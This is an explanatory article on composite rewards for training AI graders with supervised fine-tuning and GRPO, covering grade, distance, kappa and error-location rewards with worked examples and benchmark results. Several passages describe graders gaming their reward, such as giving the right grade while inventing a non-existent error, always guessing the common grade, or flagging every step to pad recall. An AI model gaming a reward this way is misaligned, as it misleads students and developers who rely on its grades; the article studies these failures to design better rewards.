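# Composite Rewards for Training AI Graders: Correctness, Reasoning Depth and Error Localisation

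## What an AI grader does and how it is trained

An AI grader, also called a verifier, judge or critic, is a language model that assesses a submission, such as an exam answer, an essay, a mathematical proof or another model's output. It returns a grade, often with a written analysis supporting the grade (the rationale) and sometimes with the location of the first error. Developers commonly train graders in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example gradings. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then grades on its own and is updated according to a numerical reward for each attempt. A composite reward combines several scores, for example for the grade, the reasoning and the location of the error, into the single number used as the reward in RL.

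### What goes in and what comes out

Graders receive different amounts of material depending on the task. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used language models to mark a practical computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Their standard prompt contained the question, its rubric (the written criteria with their points), a reference solution, marking guidelines and the student's code. The model marked one question at a time and returned a score and a rationale for each.

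Graders need to locate errors more precisely in proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) split each proof into numbered steps and asked the grader for a detailed assessment, a list of specific errors and the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if there was no error. One proof was meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The expert annotator placed the fatal error at step 9, which assumes that the only candidate found is the minimum without showing that a minimum exists. The annotator also noted a slip over a sign convention at step 5. A grader that reported only the slip at step 5 would be accurate but would miss why the proof fails.

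Some graders return far less. The prompts in *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), a system for marking short exam answers, allow only a grade and the maximum grade. A number takes little computation to produce and is easy to compare with a human mark, but students and teachers can't use it to check how the grader reached its decision.

Even when a grader returns every part of its output, the parts can disagree. Habibullah and colleagues opened the prompt with an instruction to mark harshly and never give partial credit for code that did not run, and several models began giving zeros. In two runs that the team annotated by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeroed submissions had a rationale that itemised partial credit, so checking only the rationales would have missed the fault.

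The most familiar use of AI graders is marking exams. On average, the best configuration in that experiment differed by 1.64 points out of 35 from the mean of two human graders, who differed from each other by 2.61 points. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because averaging two humans' scores cancels part of their noise. AI graders can also check proofs, including those that have no final answer to match.

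Graders also supply rewards for training other models. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof grader that gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. They used its grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs. With a large amount of computation for search and checking, that model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. If a grader used this way accepts a certain kind of flawed argument, it rewards the model in training for producing more of them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish reward models that output a single number from ones that write a critique, and they criticise the single number as opaque and unable to capture nuance.

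### Measuring a grader

To compare graders, researchers often reduce the grade to accept or reject. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid work that the grader accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid work that it rejects. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) gives as

$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

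The ordinary F1 score combines TPR with precision, the share of accepted work that is valid. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step-by-step checking of mathematics, calls its version "balanced" F1 to distinguish it from the ordinary score.

Suppose a test set holds 40 valid proofs and 60 invalid ones. A lenient grader accepts 38 of the valid proofs and rejects 18 of the invalid ones, so its TPR is 0.95 and its TNR is 0.30. A more even grader accepts 26 of the valid proofs and rejects 36 of the invalid ones, for a TPR of 0.65 and a TNR of 0.60. The plain average of the two rates is 0.625 for both graders, but balanced F1 is 0.456 for the lenient grader and 0.624 for the even one. A grader that accepted every proof would have a balanced F1 of zero.

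This kind of leniency is common. Given 888 proofs written by language models, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 95.2% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of 55.0. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of 76.0. No other model that Kong and colleagues tested in mid-2026 scored higher.

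### From imitation to reward

SFT needs a set of examples. For a grader, each example pairs an input $x$ (the question, the submission, perhaps a rubric) with a grading $y$ that someone considers good. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as the average negative log-probability of the example outputs. For $N$ examples, training minimises

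$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the $i$-th example grading. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the model finds the example texts likely.

The examples can come from people or from a stronger model. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 answers with human marks, and all five did at least as well as a human grader. SFT alone may be enough when the aim is a mark and human marks are plentiful. Rationales are harder to collect, so a larger model often writes them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-4o's yes/no verdicts on each rubric item as its SFT examples. Training on these verdicts does not teach the grader to depart from them where GPT-4o is wrong.

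That dependence on the examples is one of the two weaknesses of imitation that Jiang and colleagues point out. The other is distribution shift. During SFT the model always continues a text that the expert began, but in use it continues its own, and a small early mistake can lead it into situations that the examples never covered. Grading adds another problem, because the SFT objective sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens (the word fragments that the model writes), and the grade may be only one token among several hundred. A model that reproduces the expert's phrasing can therefore do well by the objective even if it gets the grade wrong.

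RL changes who writes the text. The model produces a grading $y$ itself, a reward function $r$ scores it, and training maximises the expected score:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

An expert's grade is enough to score the grader's attempt, so nobody has to write a reference rationale. The grader can develop its own reasoning for reaching that grade.

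RL can work without example rationales, but doing SFT first can still help. *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on judges that pick the better of two biomedical answers. It compared an 8-billion-parameter model without further training, after SFT only, after RL only, and after SFT followed by RL. SFT followed by RL did best, with 81% correct on average, while RL alone made the model about 6 percentage points worse than it was originally. A plausible reason is that RL can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, and SFT teaches it that behaviour. The experiment covers only one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

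The standard recipe adds RL after SFT, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) reports that on abductive reasoning (inferring the most likely explanation), RL on answer correctness beat SFT on fixed rationales in every held-out task for one model and in 9 of 11 for another. However, those models were solving problems, not grading. *SageLM* (2025) reports that in preliminary experiments on a judge of spoken responses, RL predicted scores better than SFT on labels alone, but SFT on labels with explanations by GPT-4 outperformed both.

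*Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with human essay scores on a scale where 1 is perfect. Compared with SFT alone, RL with one overall reward raised agreement by 0.009 on one model and lowered it by 0.003 on another. When training also included separate feedback on each trait, such as organisation or word choice, both models improved, by 0.017 and 0.008. These differences are small, but they suggest that the value of the RL stage depends a good deal on what the reward contains.

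### One step of GRPO

Most of these experiments use the same algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The earlier standard, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good attempt from an average one. GRPO drops that second model and compares attempts at the same task with each other. For a grader, one step runs like this:

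1. The current grader writes a group of $G$ gradings of the same submission. Each is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts differ.
2. The reward function scores each rollout, which gives $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The update makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

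In symbols, with the mean and standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes them out, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

*DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64 rollouts per question, Kong and colleagues use 16 per proof, and de Oliveira and colleagues use five per comparison. GRPO caps the effect of large changes in a token's probability so that a single training step doesn't change the model too much. The original version also penalises drift from a reference model, usually the SFT model, though some later work leaves this penalty out.

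The formula gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a false sentence in an otherwise successful grading is reinforced as strongly as the true ones. The advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that submission. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes. With rewards of 1 and 0, if 8 of 16 rollouts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. If 15 succeed, each of them gets about +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. The bias becomes harder to manage once several components share one reward.

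### Four gradings of one answer

In an invented example, a student has to solve $x^2 = 3x$. The student copies out the equation in step 1, divides both sides by $x$ in step 2, gets $x = 3$ in step 3, and concludes in step 4 that 3 is the only solution. But 0 is also a solution, which the student lost by dividing by $x$. Step 3 follows correctly from step 2, and the false conclusion in step 4 results from the mistake in step 2. On the scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the expert gives 0.5 and names step 2 as the first error.

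The grader now produces four rollouts. Suppose the reward is 1 if the grade equals the expert's and 0 otherwise. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, and the advantages are as follows.

| Rollout | Grade | Error it reports | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Step 2, briefly | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0.5 | An invented error in step 3, at length | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | Step 2 | 0 | −1 |
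| D | 1 | None | 0 | −1 |

The update pushes the grader towards B as strongly as towards A, even though B invented an error. It also pushes the grader away from C, which found the real mistake, as strongly as from D, which found nothing. TPR and TNR do not distinguish between A, B and C, because all three correctly reject the answer if only a grade of 1 counts as acceptance. Only D wrongly accepts it.

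A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues recognised that their grader could get the full reward by predicting the right score while reporting problems that did not exist, so they added a second model to check the reported problems, a step they call meta-verification. Kong and colleagues scored graders both on the verdict alone and on the verdict together with its reasons and error locations. The average true negative rate (TNR), the share of incorrect answers that a grader rejects, was 12.3 points lower under the stricter count, so a fair share of correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete grounds. Training on the grade alone can make this worse. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), the rated quality of an essay grader's written feedback fell from 0.698 to 0.561 after training with a reward for the score alone.

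The reward could instead depend on whether the grader locates the error correctly. Then A and C would get +1, and B and D would get −1. Both rewards favour A and penalise D, but they disagree about B and C. A student who receives B gets the mark the expert would have given, but looks for a mistake in a line that has none. A student who receives C loses half a mark, but learns to check whether $x$ could be zero. An examinations office that records only marks would want B, while a teacher might well prefer C. Anyone who combines the two rewards has to decide how much each should count, and therefore whether B or C is the better grading.

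## Rewarding a correct grade

The grade component compares the model's grade, $\hat{s}$, with the grade an expert gave the same submission, $s$. It is usually the easiest component to compute, because it needs only the grade from the expert. There are several ways to turn the two grades into a reward, and they differ most in what they train the model to do when it is uncertain.

### Exact match and distance

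The simplest reward pays 1 if the grades are equal and 0 otherwise:

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{s} = s]$$

An exact-match reward works well for accept-or-reject verdicts but wastes information on longer scales. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL* that if the expert gave 5 out of 5, a grader that answers 4 gets the same zero as one that answers 1. They trained a fine-tuned judge further with an exact-match reward and report that its correlation with the reference scores collapsed. On a nearly continuous scale, a grader would almost never earn an exact-match reward. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Ponder*, show a photograph with a reference quality score of 22.60. They criticise an earlier image grader for using a reward with discrete steps, which they say limits how precisely it can learn to score.

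A distance reward falls as the gap grows. For grades between 0 and 1 it is

$$r_{\text{dist}} = 1 - |\hat{s} - s|$$

and on other scales the gap is first divided by the length of the scale. With a true grade of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer of 4 now earns 0.75 and an answer of 1 earns 0. Shao and colleagues use this form for their proof grader. *FairJudge* (2026) also has a reward that falls linearly with the gap, but clips it at zero, so all gaps beyond the cut-off cost the same.

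Zhang and colleagues square the gap. They also replace the single grade that the model writes with the average of all possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

$$r = -(\hat{y} - s)^2, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_k k \cdot \pi_\theta(k \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $c$ is the reasoning the model has just written. A model that puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 has $\hat{y} = 4.4$. The full reward also includes a term for the probability of the correct grade. Since $\hat{y}$ depends on the model's probabilities, training can correct the final number directly, as in supervised learning, and use RL only for the reasoning. Researchers usually evaluate such judges by correlation, which is defined only for a set of grades and so can't be the reward for one rollout. Squared error can be, and Zhang and colleagues justify using it by proving that the prediction with the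 lowest expected squared error also has the highest possible Pearson correlation. On a 32-billion-parameter model, their method raised Pearson correlation by 8.4 points over the fine-tuned baseline.

When a grader is unsure, these formulas favour different grades. Suppose the grader assigns probability 0.4 to the expert's grade being 1, 0.3 to it being 4 and 0.3 to it being 5. Exact match gives the highest expected reward for the most likely grade, 1. The distance reward does so for the median, 4, and squared error for the mean, 3.1, which is not a grade the expert would give.

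### Near misses and rankings in MENLO

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, combined several of these ideas and tested them separately. Their judge reads two answers to the same prompt, in one of 47 language varieties, and grades each from 1 to 5 on a quality such as fluency or tone. For each answer, the reward pays 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a grade that is one off. It adds 1 if the two grades put the answers in the right order, counting a tie as right only if the human grades also tie. An unreadable grade costs 1 and a formatting error costs 0.2. Leaving out these penalties, the reward is

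$$R = \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}_i = s_i],\; 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[|\hat{s}_i - s_i| = 1]\right) + \mathbf{1}[\text{sign}(\hat{s}_A - \hat{s}_B) = \text{sign}(s_A - s_B)]$$

Suppose the human grades are 4 for answer A and 3 for answer B.

| Judge's grades (A, B) | Exact matches | Near misses | Ranking bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
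| 4, 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the correct grades for two answers are 4 and 3. Without the bonus, a judge that grades both answers one grade too high (5, 4) would earn the same reward as one that ranks them the wrong way round (3, 4), and less than one that calls a tie.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four versions of the reward. They measured macro-F1 and preference accuracy. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs for which the grades imply the right winner or a correct tie.

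| Reward | Macro-F1 | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 37.11 | 58.27 |
| With near-miss credit | 37.30 | 51.47 |
| With ranking bonus | 37.05 | 60.48 |
| With both | 39.44 | 60.02 |

Near-miss credit on its own barely improved the grades and lowered preference accuracy by nearly seven points, probably because it rewards hedging. Suppose a judge assigns equal probability to grades of 3, 4 and 5. Under exact match, each grade has an expected reward of one third. With near-miss credit, the expected reward is two thirds for a 4 but only half for a 3 or a 5. This encourages the judge to give 4 to both answers in a pair, and a tie is wrong whenever the human grades differ. The ranking bonus discourages such ties. With the bonus in place, near-miss credit raised macro-F1 by 2.4 points and lowered preference accuracy by only half a point. These results come from one small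 model, but they are a good reason to check how partial credit affects the rankings before adopting it.

With the full reward, RL also beat SFT on grades alone, by 6.0 points of macro-F1 on this model and 1.5 on a larger one. But for factual accuracy about local matters, training on that quality alone raised macro-F1 by only 0.6 points, and training on all four qualities together lowered it. A reward for correct grades can't supply facts the model lacks, and Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving the judge search or other tools for this quality.

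### Always guessing the common grade

Ratings in *MENLO* tend to be high, with a mean of 3.80 out of 5. In an invented set of 100 answers with the same mean, 5 have a grade of 1, 10 have a 2, 15 have a 3, 40 have a 4 and 30 have a 5. A grader that answers 4 every time without reading anything earns an average of 0.40 from exact match, 0.625 with near-miss credit and 0.80 from the distance reward. A grader that reads every answer, gets half of them exactly right and misses the rest by two grades earns 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. The near-miss and distance rewards are therefore both higher for the grader that reads nothing.

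GRPO can make this habit hard to break. Once all the rollouts for a submission give a 4, this component no longer provides a training signal. The average reward looks respectable throughout, but the constant grader's macro-F1 is only about 11 out of 100, because it scores zero on the four grades it never uses.

Li and Pan (2025), in *CEAES*, saw a milder version of this in an essay scorer that drifted towards middle grades, marking weak essays too high and strong ones too low. They suspect that the training data held too few essays at either end. They add a reward for strong and weak essays, which applies when the model's feedback resembles the reference feedback for essays of that kind. For a strong essay with true score $s$ and predicted score $\hat{s}$, the reward is $1 - (s - \hat{s})$, and for a weak one it is $1 - (\hat{s} - s)$. These formulas don't take the absolute value of the error,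 so the reward keeps rising if the scorer overshoots, which pushes it away from the middle but could also push it too far. The full system agreed with human scores slightly better than the best earlier scorer, at 0.821 against 0.817, but that comparison doesn't isolate this reward's effect. A more direct remedy is to balance the grades in the training data.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Another option is to reward a statistic that gives no credit for constant guessing. Essay-scoring research generally uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

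$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, C_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human graded $i$ and the model graded $j$, and $N$ is the number of possible grades. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each rater's grades were kept but paired at random with the other's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the difference between grades is squared, one error of two grades counts as much as four errors of one grade.

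Suppose four essays have human grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One grader gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, while another gives 3 to everything. Both are off by one grade on average, so they earn the same distance reward. The second scores higher on exact match because it gets one essay right and the first gets none, but its kappa is 0, compared with 0.71 for the first.

Kappa is computed over a set of essays, but RL needs a reward for each rollout. Do, Ryu and Lee (2024) worked on this problem in *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards*, before GRPO was common in essay scoring. Their model graded several traits of each essay, such as content, organisation and word choice. Computing kappa over a batch gave every essay in the batch the same reward, however well the model had graded it, so they added a second kappa, computed across the traits of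 a single essay, and a penalty for the size of the errors.

RL raised average agreement only slightly, from 0.695 to 0.699 with all the rewards combined. Agreement was 0.691 with the two kappas alone and 0.696 with the error penalty alone. The kappa across traits also can't measure the size of errors when the human gave every trait of an essay the same grade. The formula then gives zero if any of the model's grades is wrong, whether by one point or four, and divides zero by zero if all of them are right.

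Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, still use kappa across traits, but compute kappa for the overall grade over the model's 64 most recent gradings. Each new grading replaces the oldest one in this window, so the reward changes with every rollout. Part of the change comes from removing the oldest grading, which may be for a different essay. Larger windows give a steadier reward. On Chinese school essays, agreement on the overall grade was 0.612 with a window of 16, 0.656 with 64 and 0.659 with 128.

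The model's agreement on the overall grade rose from 0.528 after SFT to 0.579 after RL. It reached 0.656 in the full system, where the model also receives a rough score from a separate small model before it starts grading. RL therefore accounts for about 0.05 of the gain and the rough score for about 0.08. The reward also contained an error penalty and a score for the written feedback, so the 0.05 is not due to kappa alone.

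### When one essay has several grades

When a model grades several traits at once, none of these formulas can reward each grade separately under standard GRPO, which gives a whole rollout one advantage. Suppose an essay deserves 4 out of 5 for content and 2 for organisation. One rollout gives 4 and 4, and another gives 2 and 2. Each has one trait right and the other wrong by two grades, so each earns an average distance reward of 0.75. Training then reinforces or discourages the right and the wrong grade together. Adding a kappa across traits doesn't help, because the whole output still gets a single number.

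Wang and colleagues keep an overall reward but add separate feedback for each trait. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes four sets of trait grades for the same essay.
2. An overall reward scores each set on its average error, on whether the traits are in the right order relative to each other, and on its format.
3. For each trait separately, the method compares the errors of the four rollouts and normalises them.
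4. It adds the result for a trait to the advantage of the token where that trait's grade ends. Other tokens get only the overall advantage.

For a token that ends a grade, the sum is

$$a_{\text{token}} = a_{\text{overall}} + \lambda f$$

where $a_{\text{overall}}$ comes from the overall reward, $f$ is the trait feedback, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The method then normalises these sums across the four rollouts. In the example, the first rollout would get positive feedback on its content grade and negative feedback on its organisation grade, and the second would get the reverse.

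Wang and colleagues' method gave a small but consistent improvement over standard GRPO. With the same prompts and three random seeds, it reached an average kappa of 0.7316, against 0.7272 for GRPO, and did better on 40 of the 44 combinations of essay question and trait. Removing only the trait feedback lowered average agreement across traits from 0.726 to 0.721, though agreement on the overall grade rose from 0.777 to 0.784. Too much trait feedback also made results worse. Removing the essay question and the trait descriptions from the prompt lowered the average to 0.716, a larger drop than removing any part of the reward caused.

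A simpler solution is to have the model grade one trait at a time, so that each reward belongs to exactly one grade. This scored 0.7307, against 0.7342 for the joint method in the same comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant. The joint method saves computation by producing all the grades in one output, but the evidence gives little reason to prefer it for accuracy.

### The same grade for the wrong reason

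The four gradings of the student's answer to $x^2 = 3x$ show what the grade component leaves out. The expert gave the answer 0.5 and located the error in step 2, where the student divides by $x$.

| Rollout | Grade | Error it reports | Distance reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Step 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0.5 | An invented error in step 3 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | Step 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| D | 1 | None | 0.5 | −1 |

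C and D now earn half a point each instead of the zero they got under exact match, but after GRPO's normalisation the advantages are the same as before. The distance formula changes the update only when the wrong rollouts in a group miss by different amounts. If the expert had given the answer full marks, exact match would have pushed the model away from A, B and C equally, while the distance reward would have given A and B zero advantage and pushed the model away from C alone.

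Distance also doesn't show whether a grade is too high or too low. C is too harsh and D is too lenient, but both get the same penalty, even though D would pass a wrong answer as correct. A and B differ more, but no formula based on the grade can separate them because their grades are identical.

Cai and colleagues are more optimistic about rewarding the grade alone. They argue that as an image grader's scores become more accurate, its descriptions of the faults do too, even though the reward doesn't check them. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, however, an essay grader gave worse feedback after training on the score alone. The length of the scale may partly explain the difference. An image grader would find it hard to score a dark, blurred photograph near the correct 22.60 out of 100 without detecting those faults. With only three possible grades, B could invent an error and still give the right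 grade.

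## Rewarding the location of errors

Rollouts A and B gave the student's answer the same grade, but only A found the mistake in step 2. A location component can give them different scores by comparing the step the grader names, $\hat{j}$, with the step an expert marked as the first error, $j$. Either number is −1 if there is no error to report. Turning the two numbers into a score is easy, but deciding which error the expert should mark and collecting enough reliable markings are harder.

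### One wrong step

The strictest reward pays only for the right step:

$$r_{\text{loc}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{j} = j]$$

For the four gradings of $x^2 = 3x$, this gives A and C a reward of 1 and B and D a reward of 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D.

A softer version pays more for closer guesses. For a submission with $n$ steps, it could be

$$r_{\text{near}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{|\hat{j} - j|}{n-1} & \text{if both name a step} \\ 1 & \text{if both report no error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

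B named step 3 instead of step 2, so it is off by one out of a possible three and earns 0.67. The average of the four rewards is also 0.67, so B's advantage is zero and training would no longer discourage the invented error. Adjacent steps can play different roles in the argument. Step 3 follows correctly from step 2, so a grader that objects to step 3 has misunderstood the solution, even though its answer is only one step off.

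Partial credit makes more sense when the boundaries between steps are arbitrary. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a widely used test of error location, from solutions written by language models. Some solutions were split into many tiny fragments and others into a few long paragraphs, so the team had a language model split them again into complete reasoning steps before experts labelled them. Without that preparation, a grader could find the sentence containing the error and still lose the whole reward because of where a line break fell. But many errors in the data fall in the first few steps, so a grader could also earn partial credit by always naming an early step.

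### Several wrong steps, and regions

A submission can contain more than one error. *MPBench* (2025), a test of error detection in problems with text and images, has separate tasks for finding the first error and for finding all of them. If the grader flags a set of steps $F$ and the expert marked a set $E$, the usual scores are

$$P = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|F|}, \qquad R = \frac{|F \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

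Precision $P$ is the share of flags that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of errors that the grader found. In a ten-step solution with two errors, a grader that flags every step has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so its $F_1$ is 0.33. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) recommends adding a precision term to any reward based on recall, because recall alone rewards padding. Recall is undefined for error-free submissions, because $E$ is empty, so they need a separate rule.

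Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, discourage padding in another way. Their grader labels every step of a proof as correct or incorrect, and they count all steps after the first error as incorrect. $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the grader labels correct, and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a flawed proof, the reward is

$$r = 0.7 \cdot R_c R_i + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{v} = v]$$

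where $\hat{v}$ and $v$ are the grader's verdict and the true verdict on the whole proof. For an error-free proof, the product gives way to a score of 1 if the grader labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. Flagging everything makes $R_c$ zero and flagging nothing makes $R_i$ zero, unless the very first step is wrong, in which case flagging everything is the right answer. The reward also falls to zero if the verdict contradicts the grader's own step labels.

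In one of their proofs, steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A grader that flags only step 6 has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0.5$, for a total reward of 0.65. Because every step after an error counts as incorrect, this reward also gives partial credit by distance and has the same weakness. In the student's answer, steps 2 to 4 would count as incorrect. If B labels steps 3 and 4 incorrect, its product is 0.67, as before. It also earns the 0.3 for the verdict, which makes its advantage slightly positive, at 0.18, so training would reinforce the invented error.

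For errors in images or passages of text, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{G} \cap G|}{|\hat{G} \cup G|}$$

$\hat{G}$ is the grader's region and $G$ is the expert's. Suppose the expert marks words 41 to 60 of a 200-word essay and the grader marks words 51 to 70. The two regions share 10 words and together cover 30, so the IoU is 0.33. Marking the whole essay would score only 0.10. For a single pair of regions, $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so both measures rank rollouts in the same order, but IoU gives partial overlap a lower score. A region that does not overlap the expert's scores zero, whether it is in the next sentence or on the next page.

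### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four datasets, which range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). For each solution, the grader has to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The score combines two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, a_{\text{err}} \, a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}$$

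Here $a_{\text{err}}$ is the share of flawed solutions for which the grader names the right step, and $a_{\text{cor}}$ is the share of error-free solutions for which it outputs −1. The formula has the same form as balanced F1, but $a_{\text{err}}$ is stricter than the true negative rate because the grader gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it names the wrong step.

About 35% of the solutions are error-free, so a grader that always answers −1 would be right 35% of the time, but its $F_1$ would be zero. A grader that always names some step also has an $F_1$ of zero, because its $a_{\text{cor}}$ is zero. Some models come close to the first extreme. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-72B recognised 96.3% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones. The plain average of these two accuracies is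 57.7, but the $F_1$ is 31.7.

Developers can't use this score as the reward for a single rollout, because each submission is either flawed or error-free. They can instead reward exact matches and balance the two kinds of submission in the training data, so that always giving either verdict earns little more than always giving the other.

Scores on ProcessBench have changed less since 2024 than one might expect.

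| Model | Reported | Average $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 2024 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 87.9 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | late 2026 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | late 2026 | 79.8 |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels | late 2026 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | late 2026 | 84.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | late 2026 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | late 2026 | 84.9 |

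o1-mini's higher score on ProcessBench is weak evidence that it checks proofs better than Claude Fable 5.1, because the prompts differed. Zheng and colleagues asked for one step number, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who tested the Claude and GPT-5.6 models, asked for a label for every step. The benchmark's labels may also explain part of the gap, since Zheng and colleagues admit that some could be wrong for the harder problems. Either way, ProcessBench no longer separates strong graders well. On Hard2Verify, which has harder problems, the small model trained on human labels reached a balanced accuracy of 63.1, while Claude Fable 5.1 reached 86.0.

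### First error or fatal error?

Zheng and colleagues had annotators mark only the first error because it is unclear whether the steps after it count as correct. If a step computes $x = 2$ when it should be 3, the following steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong value, and annotators could reasonably call them right or wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make the argument precise by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is the solution up to a given step, and it is wrong if it contains any error. Once a prefix is wrong, every longer one is wrong too, so the label changes at most once, at the first error.

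This also gives a neat way to express uncertainty about the location. If a model assigns probability $q_t$ to step $t$ being correct given what came before, then Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compute the probability that the first error is at step $j$ as

$$p(j) = (1 - q_j) \prod_{t<j} q_t$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_2 = 0.3$, the probability that the first error is in step 2 is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$.

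Kong and colleagues object that the first error in a proof is often trivial. Their experts read to the end and distinguish fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. They record the steps with recoverable errors, the first fatal step, an analysis and suggested corrections. In their proof about the circle, the sign slip in step 5 is recoverable and the missing existence argument in step 9 is fatal. Suppose that three graders read this proof and that a first-error annotator would have stopped at step 5.

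| Grader reports | First-error match | Fatal-error match | $F_1$ over both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 only | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Step 9 only | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both, with step 9 as fatal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

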